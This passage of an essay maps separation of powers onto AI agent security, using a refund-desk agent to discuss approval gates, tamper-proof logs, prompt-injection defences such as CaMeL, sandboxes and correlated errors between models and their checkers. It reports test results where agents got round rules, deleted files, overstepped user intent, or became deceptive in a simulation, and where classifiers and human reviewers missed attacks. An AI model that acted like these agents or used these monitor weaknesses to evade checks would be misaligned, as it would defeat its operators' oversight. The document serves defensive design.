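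An AI agent does not have the same claim to be presumed honest as a member of a licensing board, who has a professional reputation and may face legal consequences for misconduct. If a model decides that a customer deserves a refund and then reviews its own decision, the retailer must test the model to find out whether the second answer is any more reliable than the first. A doctor who loses before a licensing board can also usually appeal to an outside court. For a defrauded customer, the nearest equivalents are the bank and the courts, which normally act after the money has gone.

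### Matching the parts

The table sets the main elements of divided government beside the retailer's deployment.

| Element | In divided government | At the support desk | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | A legislature passes general rules before particular cases arise | Managers write the refund policy | Customers do not elect the managers |
| Execution | An executive carries out the rules and defends its own powers | The agent issues refunds | The agent has no office that it wants to defend |
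| Judgment | Courts decide whether a rule covers a case | A clerk or policy gate agrees to a payment or refuses it | The checker works for the retailer, which is one side of the dispute |
| Budget | A legislature grants money but ideally cannot starve the courts | The retailer sets the refund total and the clerk's hours | A program needs no salary, and the retailer can cut the clerk's time |
| Appointment | Members of different branches gain office by different routes | The retailer picks the model, the gate and the clerk | Every appointment comes from one operator |
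| Removal | Fixed terms or permanent tenure protect officials | The retailer can switch off the agent or move the clerk | A program has no career to lose, while a clerk does |
| Amendment | Changing the constitution needs a special majority or a public vote | An administrator edits the policy | One person may be able to do it in minutes |

The largest difference is motive. Madison relied on officials who want to keep their powers, but a model assigned to check refunds has no stake in keeping its veto. Models can behave as if they had interests. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nobody had rewarded deception. These agents gained wealth 234% faster than the honest ones. But a tendency to deceive for gain does not give a model a reason to refuse a bad refund, so a designer should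 not expect two models to check each other the way rival officials do.

The motives have to come from the people around the programs. If finance bears the cost of fraud and the support team answers for delays, each has a reason to notice the other's mistakes. A policy gate applies its rule regardless of anyone's motives, but whether the rule stays strict depends on who wants it strict and whether they have the means to keep it that way.

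Having a single operator is a harder problem to solve. Finance can appoint the clerk, and the retailer can require a director's approval before anyone moves the clerk to another post. These steps protect the clerk from the support team but not from the company's owners, much as separate branches stop checking one another when one party controls them all. The arrangement can limit the agent and the staff who run it, but if the retailer itself decides to cheat its customers, its own checkers probably won't stop it.

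It also matters whether an agent must ask for approval or decides when to ask. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe, 2010) compares presidents who decide alone, presidents who need the consent of Congress and presidents who may choose to seek it. In its model, voters correct for biased politicians by rewarding or punishing them at elections, and rely less on this crude remedy when internal checks exist. Voters can punish a president who should have asked Congress and did not. An agent faces no election, so it should not choose which payout changes the clerk sees. The retailer can switch the agent off, but this remedy is also crude because it stops the refunds the agent handles correctly.

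### Separation of duty under another name

For a single payment, separation of powers is largely what security engineers call separation of duty. Both require a second principal to agree, and both fail if one principal controls the other. Clark and Wilson's 1987 model separated a kind of rule-making from execution, because the person who certified a program for use on company records could not also run it. The ban on investigators deciding a factually related case closely resembles Simon and Zurko's history-based rule, under which nobody may take every step of a task on the same object.

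The objection leaves out whom the clerk works for, which can differ even when the permissions are the same. Say the agent can propose a new payout account but not approve it, and the clerk can approve one but not propose it. The clerk might work for the head of support, who earns a bonus for closing tickets quickly and can move the clerk to another job. Or the clerk might work for finance, which bears the losses from fraud, and the head of support would have no influence over the clerk's pay or job.

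Both versions satisfy the policy

ssod({propose account, approve account}, 2)

and in both, the smallest coalition that can change an account has two members. *AuthorityLens* would therefore give them the same score. Madison's questions about appointment, pay and motive do distinguish the two versions, and the clerk in finance will probably refuse more of the thief's requests.

The constitutional comparison also raises the question of who can change the rules. If the head of support can delete the rule that requires the clerk's approval, the two-person requirement lasts only as long as the head of support wants it to. An engineer could find this problem by counting coalitions, but only if the list of outcomes included "changing the approval rule". Someone who starts from a constitution is likely to include it, because constitutions have to specify who can amend them.

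The comparison helps less with the daily work. It does not help the retailer decide which payments need a clerk's review, or help the clerk distinguish a thief from the real customer. Some risky actions also fit none of the three branches. When the agent opens a customer's record, it makes no rule and judges no case, but it may still expose private information. Deciding whether that action is executive or judicial would not help a designer prevent the exposure.

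### A literal version for many agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) applies the three branches of government literally. It is designed for agents that belong to different owners and trade with one another on the open internet, where no single company can impose rules. The design runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and uses smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that run as written.

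The agents form the legislature. An agent can propose how to divide a piece of work if at least five agents sponsor the proposal. The others discuss it and rank the alternatives, and the vote counts only if 60% of them take part. A program then checks the winning proposal against limits that people have set, including budget limits. If the proposal passes this check, it becomes a smart contract that states the tasks, deadlines and payments.

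The executive is software. Agents compete for the work, but their important actions must pass through the contract, which records them and can freeze an agent whose behaviour looks unusual. The judiciary is a panel of at least five people who review disputes and can freeze agents, punish their owners or amend the basic rules. Panel members may not judge cases that involve their own agents, and a two-thirds majority of the panel can fine a member.

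The agents write rules about the work, but cannot change how the system measures their reputations or what deposits they must make. Ruan and Zhang hope that anyone will be able to inspect these rules, even though nobody can inspect an agent's reasoning. A readable contract can still contain a bad rule, and the automatic check catches only the faults its designers anticipated. The design also relies on a group of agents that come with the system to run the debates and turn decisions into contracts.

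Their answer to the problem of motive is more promising. Each agent has a human owner, who puts down a deposit and can lose it if the agent misbehaves. The agent doesn't need any ambition, because the owner has a financial reason to control it. This is close to Madison's idea of tying a person's interest to an office, though here the agent acts and the owner bears the consequences. The scheme relies on most owners being reasonable and on the system detecting misconduct often enough for the penalty to matter.

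Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment in which 200 agents share a pool of resources and 15% of the agents try to undermine the system. It compares four levels of governance, from no rules to all three branches, with ten runs of each. The experiment was still a plan when they described it, and they had not yet chosen the main model, so it does not show that the arrangement works. Under the default settings, the system would also run a monthly deficit, paying out $98,700 and taking in $51,000.

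A retailer with one support agent does not need an elected legislature of agents, and letting the agent help write the refund policy would leave the retailer worse off. The deposit would not help either, because the retailer owns the agent, employs the clerk and would fund the deposit itself, so any fine would only move money between its own accounts. The retailer would instead have to hold particular people responsible for the loss and give them control over particular steps.

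## Separating the proposing, approving, executing and auditing of an act

To refund a large order, somebody has to decide that the customer should get the money, check that the policy allows it, send the payment and keep a record. An agent with a broad role can do all of this alone. When the steps are separated, the agent only proposes the refund. A checker approves it, a separate program makes the payment, and an auditor later reads a log that the agent cannot write to.

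### One refund, four parts

Suppose a customer writes that a $420 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order and concludes that the customer should get the money back. It has no tool that sends money, so it files a request with fixed fields:

- Operation: refund
- Order: 58213
- Amount: $420.00
- Pay to: the card that paid for the order, with its identifier
- Ticket: 90177
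- Reason: arrived broken

A request must name an operation from a short list and give the amount as a number. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing's study of an agent that runs commands on a computer, uses the same kind of request so that the checker never has to work out what a line of code would do.

A policy gate receives the request first and looks up the order in the retailer's records. It refuses the request if the order belongs to someone else, cost less than $420 or has already been refunded. Since the amount is over $50, the gate passes the request to a clerk, who sees it beside the customer's email and the order record. If the clerk agrees, the gate issues an approval. The executor, a small program that holds the payment key, checks the approval and pays. An auditor in the finance department later compares the log with the payments that left the account.

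| Part | Who or what does it | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The agent | File a request | Approve it or send money |
| Approving | The policy gate and, above $50, a clerk | Agree or refuse | Start a refund or change its amount |
| Executing | A payment program | Pay an approved refund once | Choose the amount or the payee |
| Auditing | An employee in finance | Read the log and the payment records | Change either of them or send money |

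*Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) proposes a similar path called Policy-Execution-Authorization. Despite its name, the "Policy" layer is the language model, which only proposes actions. The authorization layer checks each proposal with a series of programs and issues an approval, and the execution layer does what the approval allows. Xiang's proof that every action needs a valid approval assumes that no other route to an action exists, and the retailer has to make sure of that. If the agent's old refund tool still has a working payment key, the agent can use it and skip the other three parts.

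### Binding the approval to the payment

Suppose the clerk approves "request 311", and the executor then looks up request 311 and makes whatever payment it specifies. Between the approval and the lookup, the agent might read another email and change the amount to $4,200. The clerk's approval would then cover a payment that the clerk never saw.

To prevent this, the gate can calculate a hash of the request, which is a short code that depends on its entire content. Changing a single digit of the amount produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second request with the same one. Let *m* be the request that the clerk approved and *H* the hash function. The approval contains *H*(*m*), a serial number and an expiry time, and the gate signs it so that the agent cannot write an approval itself. When the executor receives a request *m*′, it pays only if

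*H*(*m*′) = *H*(*m*)

and the approval is both unexpired and unused.

Designers can easily hash the wrong thing. Jing's first version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so the agent could get approval for one file and run another. In an end-to-end test of seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. After the executor began checking the file's exact bytes, none of the seven ran.

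A refund can have the same gap. If the request specifies only "the account on file", its hash stays the same when somebody changes that account, so the request has to identify the account itself. Xiang also ties each approval to a code for the state of the system, so that the approval stops working when that state changes. Xiang's example approval lasts 120 seconds and allows a payment of up to 500, but it names no payee. The retailer should want an approval to specify both the payee and the exact amount.

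An approval must also work only once, since a $420 approval used twice costs the retailer $840. A later version of Jing's system at first blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. It blocked all of them after Jing made each approval single-use. The executor now records each use itself. Before that, a failure elsewhere in the system could leave a used approval appearing unused.

Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) adds that if several copies of the executor are running, each must check and use an approval in a single operation. Otherwise two copies could both pay on the same approval, much as two simultaneous refunds could get past the $50 limit.

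Even a single executor can crash between acting in the outside world and recording the result, since these are separate operations, as Eisenach and colleagues point out in *L3M*. The executor would then not know whether the customer had received the money. If it simply tried again, the retailer might pay twice on one approval. It could instead ask the payment service whether the payment went through, or resend the payment under the same serial number if the service ignores duplicates.

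*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several other designs that deal with the link between a decision and the act that follows, including Atomic Decision Boundaries and Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. The first couples each decision to its effect, and the second gives each action a certificate that other programs can verify.

### A log the agent cannot write

In Goujon's AAM/5C design, a program on the path to each resource checks the approval and logs the act before passing it on. If it cannot write the log entry, it rejects the act. Every payment that takes this path therefore leaves a record, provided the program works correctly.

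Payments could still be made by some other path. Goujon would measure this by comparing the resource's own records with the log. The retailer's auditor would check the payment service's list of refunds for any without a log entry. Goujon acknowledges that this misses acts an agent causes under the identity of a person or another program. For example, if the agent changed a payout account through the retailer's spreadsheet, the payment system would record a change by the import program.

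The people and programs that approve acts should not control the log. AAM/5C uses five signing keys, including one for approvals and one for sealing the log, and no person or program may hold more than one. Someone with both the policy key and the log key could permit an act and then delete the record of it.

A log can also lose entries without anybody tampering with it. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. A lock that lets only one program write at a time eliminated the loss in Jing's tests, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The system also skipped damaged entries silently until Jing added a check that counts them. A busy refund desk could easily have several programs writing to its log at once, so its auditor shouldn't assume that a refund missing from the log never happened.

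Xiang would also stop the agent from reading the log, because an agent that could see why each request failed might learn exactly where the limits are. The agent would get only a status code, which is enough to tell a customer whether the refund went through. It could still learn something from a long series of refusals, so the auditor should look for one. The auditor should also look for a gate that has never refused anything, which AAM/5C lists among several signs of empty procedure to check for each quarter.

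### Who may change the rules

L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues built at Amazon, protects the rules by controlling how authority passes from one agent to another. Each agent has a grant that lists what it may do. A person writes the first grant, and an agent that starts a helper can give the helper only permissions within its own. L3M rejects a request for wider permissions instead of narrowing it. No agent can issue itself a grant or write to the place where L3M stores agents' grants.

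Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about programs. They proved that the checks on grants have these properties, which is unusually strong evidence for a security design. But the proofs cover individual checks, not the whole system in operation. They also depend on people withholding the "wild" permission, which allows commands to run outside any sandbox. An agent with that permission could reach the file that contains its own grant, and the only safeguard would be a review of the command.

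L3M's second rule is that no process that can read private data may also send it. The system enforces this for some software builds. Once a step has read private source code, neither that step nor any later one can use the network. For agents, the rule is optional. People can follow it by giving only one agent access to the private files and only another access to the network, and letting the two exchange messages.

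This arrangement limits how much can leak. Let *S* be the private data, *M* the private agent's messages, *E* everything the other agent sends out, and *Z* what is already public. If the messages always total *k* bytes, then

*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, and *H*(*M* | *Z*) is the amount of information in the messages beyond what is public. The second agent can send out any amount of data, but information about the private data reaches it only through the messages. The limit assumes that the agents have no other channel, such as the timing of their messages, and L3M does not yet enforce it.

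With 100 bytes of messages, at most 800 bits can leak. This would prevent the retailer's agent from exporting its customer records in bulk, but 100 bytes is still enough for a customer's name and bank account number. The retailer would also have to split its support agent in two, because that agent both reads customer records and sends email. L3M would not enforce this split. Eisenach and colleagues note that the system lets a person give one agent access to both the private files and the network.

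L3M therefore protects the rules from agents but not from the person who writes the first grant. AAM/5C also protects the rules from a single member of staff. Any change that loosens them, such as raising a limit or adding a new kind of permitted act, requires signatures from both the person who sets the agents' objectives and a policy auditor. The auditor may not draft rules they audit. Either signatory can tighten the rules immediately without the other's approval.

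At the retailer, the head of support could no longer delete the rule that requires a clerk's approval, because removing an approval loosens the policy. But if fraud suddenly increased, one authorised person could lower the agent's refund limit without waiting for a second signature. Goujon's reason for the difference is that refusing more requests creates no new security risk, though it can still leave honest customers waiting for their money.

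Changes to the rules also have to apply to approvals that the gate has already issued. AAM/5C numbers each version of the policy, and the program that checks approvals rejects any issued under a version that staff have withdrawn. To return to an earlier policy, staff publish it again under a new number, because reinstating the old number could make cancelled approvals valid again.

Requiring two signatures does not help if both signers are dishonest or neither reads the change. Goujon lists an insider signing a malicious policy as one of two threats that the model's main technical defences do not protect strongly against, because a program cannot distinguish such a policy from a legitimate one. An attacker who took over the component that decides on requests could also expand the agents' permissions without any signature. Goujon presents AAM/5C as a conceptual design and reports no measurements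 of it.

### Separating the planner from what it reads

The four-part path checks the agent's proposals but does not stop a thief's email from influencing them. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the proposing step. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. A program called an interpreter then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before each tool call.

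TechSpot explains that the planning model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A line of the plan might fetch the latest email and assign it to a variable without showing the text to the planning model. If a sensitive action depends on untrusted data, the interpreter can block it or ask the user. In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of little progress towards a robust solution.

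As with Progent, the retailer's own instruction would have to serve as the trusted request. The thief's email could not then add a step to the plan. If the plan already included changing the payout account, the new account number would carry a label showing that it came from an email. A rule could then send the change to the clerk, who would still have to contact the customer.

The plan also has to cover what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that work through a computer's screen. The planning model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for different situations. A second model then identifies from the screen which situation applies, and the system stops if a separate check detects an attack. A plan for a support desk would need many branches, since customers can write about anything.

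L3M can do something similar for a single question. An agent that needs to know whether a web page reports a certain fault can have a helper with no permissions read the page. The helper may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and a program turns any other answer into "unclear". With three possible answers, the page can pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent. The retailer could ask in this way whether an email reports damage, though a thief could still get a "yes" by lying.

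Xiang's design instead compares the meaning of each proposal with the user's original request. In a test with 5,000 tasks designed to lead the model away from that request, the comparison reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 3.9%. Like MetaPermit, the comparison would not help against a thief who writes the request. In another test, with 10,000 hostile inputs and simulated tools, no action ran without a valid approval, but a harmful payment that the rules permitted would have counted as validly approved.

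### How much each layer stopped

Jing measured what the layers of such a design contribute, using an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. The design has a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. It is named after the Three Departments of imperial China, which separately drafted, reviewed and carried out orders. The 313 test cases consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get round the rules, 31 attempts to misuse an approval or change something after it was given, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file.

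The gate can allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a person. In the main results, Jing counted every referral as approved, assuming that an agent might give the approval itself. The figures therefore measure how much the programs stopped without human judgement.

Jing first tested whether instructions alone would be enough. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. By majority answer, the models let through 53, 56 and 59 of 59 attempts to get round the rules, and they blocked at most one of 30 ordinary tasks. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

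Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission, even though the model had followed its instructions by asking. The results therefore exaggerate how often the models ignored the instruction to ask. They do show that the instruction offers little protection unless someone independent answers the request.

Jing then compared eight versions of the system on the full set of cases. The table shows the five versions most relevant here and omits five attacks that could not have run on any version.

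| Version | Successful attacks, out of 117 | Changes after approval that it blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | Not reported | 0 |
| Simple gate | 51 (43.6%) | 2 of 27 (7.4%) | 0 |
| Full division | 36 (30.8%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) | 0 |
| Full division with a check of the approved bytes | 36 (30.8%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 0 |
| The same with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 6 (11.1%) |

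Only the last two steps add one mechanism each. The check of the approved bytes blocked nine more changes made after approval, but it made no difference to the 117 attacks because none of them involved such changes. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that succeeded without it.

The earlier steps changed several things at once. Compared with the simple gate, the full division also accepted a second kind of request, kept an audit log and handled failures differently, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the fall from 43.6% to 30.8% came from dividing duties. A version that accepted only requests with fixed fields had a success rate of 22.2%, but it faced only 18 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

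### What the sandbox did

A sandbox limits which resources a running program can reach, regardless of who approved it. An attacker can word the same operation in many ways, and a gate that checks commands may miss some of them. The sandbox restricts access to the files themselves, so the wording matters much less.

The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 whose outcome could be judged, five (7.6%) took effect. The model had predicted none of these five, so the close match between the two rates is partly luck. In one of the five, the agent deleted a decoy file outside its workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions less strictly than other changes. Testing only whether the agent could write to outside files would have missed this.

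In a further test, Jing ran attacks with the sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the attack ran only with the sandbox off, and in none did it run only with the sandbox on. This is good evidence that the boundary matters, although turning the sandbox off also disabled an approval step. With the sandbox off, two attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. The gate, its rules and the log were all outside the area the agent was supposed to be able to change, and a division of duties depends on keeping them there.

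The sandbox also caused all the wrongful blocking of ordinary work. The gate blocked none of the 54 ordinary tasks, but it allowed work in both the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed changes only in the current working directory. Some tasks that the gate approved therefore failed in the sandbox. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same limits should prevent some of these failures. With so few tasks, the true rate of wrongly blocked work could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

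Limiting what the agent could reach reduced its performance more in L3M. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line. With the command line available and no review, the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks within three attempts. When it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%.

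Jing's results favour access control over divided government more than the design's name suggests. The last large gain came from limiting what the agent could access, and so did the blocked work. The simple gate prevented more attacks than the sandbox, 64 against 27, but its written rules about permitted operations are also close to access control. The experiment could not show what a second person's judgement adds, because it counted every request for a person's approval as approved. The clearest gain from dividing the process came from checking that the executor ran exactly what the gate had approved.

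A sandbox might help a refund desk less than it helped Jing's agent. A payment to a thief uses the same program and network connection as a payment to a customer, so a sandbox can't block one without blocking the other. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a sandbox permits outgoing email and an injected instruction makes the agent send private data in a plausible message. The retailer therefore relies more on the gate's rules and on the clerk. It can still limit its losses by paying refunds from a separate bank account that holds only enough for one day and cannot be overdrawn. Even if the agent, the gate, the clerk and the executor all failed on the same day, a thief could take no more than the balance.

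## Choosing a checker that does not share the agent's errors

A second principal's agreement protects the retailer only if that principal refuses bad requests the agent would have carried out. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that party politics often defeats Madison's plan for the branches of government to check one another. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, they think, Congress has too little interest in its own power to seriously check the president.

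According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, a single party has controlled the US government more often than not since 1832, so checks would usually be weak. Levinson and Pildes don't expect the courts to make up for this, because judges generally uphold a president's actions if Congress has authorised or silently accepted them. They propose giving the minority party oversight tools, such as subpoena power, during one-party control.

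Critics reply that officials sometimes defend their institution against their own party. The law professor Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought it might overstate its thesis in places. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried, without notable success, to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president. In the same administration, Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy James Comey resisted White House pressure to authorise a surveillance programme they believed was unlawful. The legal scholar Elinson objects instead that Congress has yet to mount a sustained defence of its powers even when opposing parties hold Congress and the presidency, and that disagreements within each party matter too.

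An agent and a checker built on the same model can fail together, much as two branches of government can when one party controls both. They learned from the same data, so a story that convinces one will often convince the other. If both also read the thief's email, the thief needs only one convincing story. The replies to Levinson and Pildes also apply here. A checker built on the agent's model may still catch errors if it has different information, and one from another company may make the same mistakes.

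### What a shared error costs

Suppose the agent and the checker each miss a harmful act with probability *p*. The agent misses it by proposing the act, and the checker misses it by approving. Then

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss acts independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which for two such events is the difference between P(both miss) and *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

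Suppose the agent and the checker each miss 10% of harmful acts, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. Then 1% of harmful acts get past both when *r* is 0, and 5.5% do when *r* is 0.5. Of the acts the agent misses, the checker also misses 10% when *r* is 0 and 55% when *r* is 0.5. A test of the checker alone would not reveal this difference, because its overall miss rate is 10% in both cases.

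When the agent and the checker have different miss rates, *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *pq* + *r* · √(*p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*))

A checker that misses more harmful acts can therefore be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the agent's. If the agent and the checker each miss 10% of harmful acts, and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, then 6.0% of harmful acts get past both. If the checker instead misses 30%, but the correlation is 0.07, then 4.0% get past both. Both correlations come from measurements of real models.

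### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

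These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They are not values of *r*, which also depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question, but they do suggest that models make similar errors. Pairs from the same company agreed more often on their wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

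Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. The graders overrated weaker models, because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. A checker that decides by whether it would have issued the refund itself has the same weakness.

Two studies from 2026 measured *r*. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly deciding whether one sentence followed from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

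A standard formula converts this correlation into a number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The result can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6, however many judges of this kind someone adds. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

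Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by asking them which of two chatbot answers was better. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were nearly uncorrelated with those of the leading models.

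The table shows what these correlations would mean for an agent and a checker that each miss 10% of harmful acts.

| Models compared | Average correlation of errors | Acts that would get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checkers, for comparison | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Kohli's nine judges | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Three Gemini models from Google | 0.42 | 4.8% |
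| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |

The three models in the last row come from three different companies, but they shared more of their errors than three models from Google did. Across all six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within Google (0.40). They could not identify the cause. Adjusting for how difficult each item was for the small models hardly changed the correlation.

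A small open model may share fewer of the agent's errors, but it would also refuse many good refunds. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

None of these judges was examining a payment or facing an attacker, so the retailer should not treat 0.56 as the correlation for its own desk. An attacker could raise the correlation by looking for text that fools several models at once. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs took 72 hidden-instruction attacks that had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 and ran each one ten times on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts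 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without a reviewer, but almost never against Anthropic's newer models. Attacks developed on one company's model can therefore work on another's, so buying the agent and the checker from different companies is weak protection on its own.

### Programs, models and people

A fixed program is the checker least likely to share a model's mistakes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a gate that gives the same decision on the same action whichever model proposed it. An agent cannot persuade the gate with a good explanation, whereas models that were only told to ask for approval let most of the dangerous operations through. The gate was weak against disguised commands. For example, attackers used a protected file's shortened name or assembled a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces.

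The fixed fields in the retailer's refund form remove most of these disguises. A request can still satisfy every rule and be wrong, such as one for a $35 refund on a lamp that arrived intact. The agent will probably miss that one too. Even two checkers with nothing in common can tend to miss the same requests if neither has the information needed to detect the lie.

A model can judge requests that nobody wrote a rule for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports how often it errs:

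- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.
- It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

The last figure is the most relevant but also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A model checking refunds might similarly treat a customer's complaint about a late payment as a request to change the payout account.

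The classifier is a Claude model from the same builder as the agent, but Anthropic gives it different information. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent's arguments therefore cannot influence its decision, and hidden instructions in a file or web page never reach it. When the developers put this material back, the classifier did worse on the cases where the agent had gone too far. The restriction also means that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

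People can find out information that is not available to a program or a model, but they often approve requests without looking. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests according to the March account and 97% according to the August one. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study. During each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it.

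| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than employees with real files, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the difference is too large for either fact to explain easily.

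The table also shows how little a person would have added to the classifier. People caught six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both approvals would therefore have reduced the number of dangerous commands let through only from 116 to 110. Shared errors were part of the problem, but even if people's errors had been fully independent of the classifier's, people this inattentive would have caught only about 16 of the 116.

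The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that people look harder when they are asked less often and about something they can judge. This supports sending the clerk only payout changes and large refunds. The clerk's main advantage is still being able to phone the customer, and a clerk who only reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" doesn't use it.

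### Why more agents can make things worse

Since models are cheaper than clerks, the retailer might prefer to add several more agents and have them check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

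Each team had a manager and eight coders, each of whom wrote one part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. No agent was hostile, and all of them knew both goals.

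The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Agents tended to stay within their own part of the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Madison made a similar complaint about Pennsylvania's executive council.

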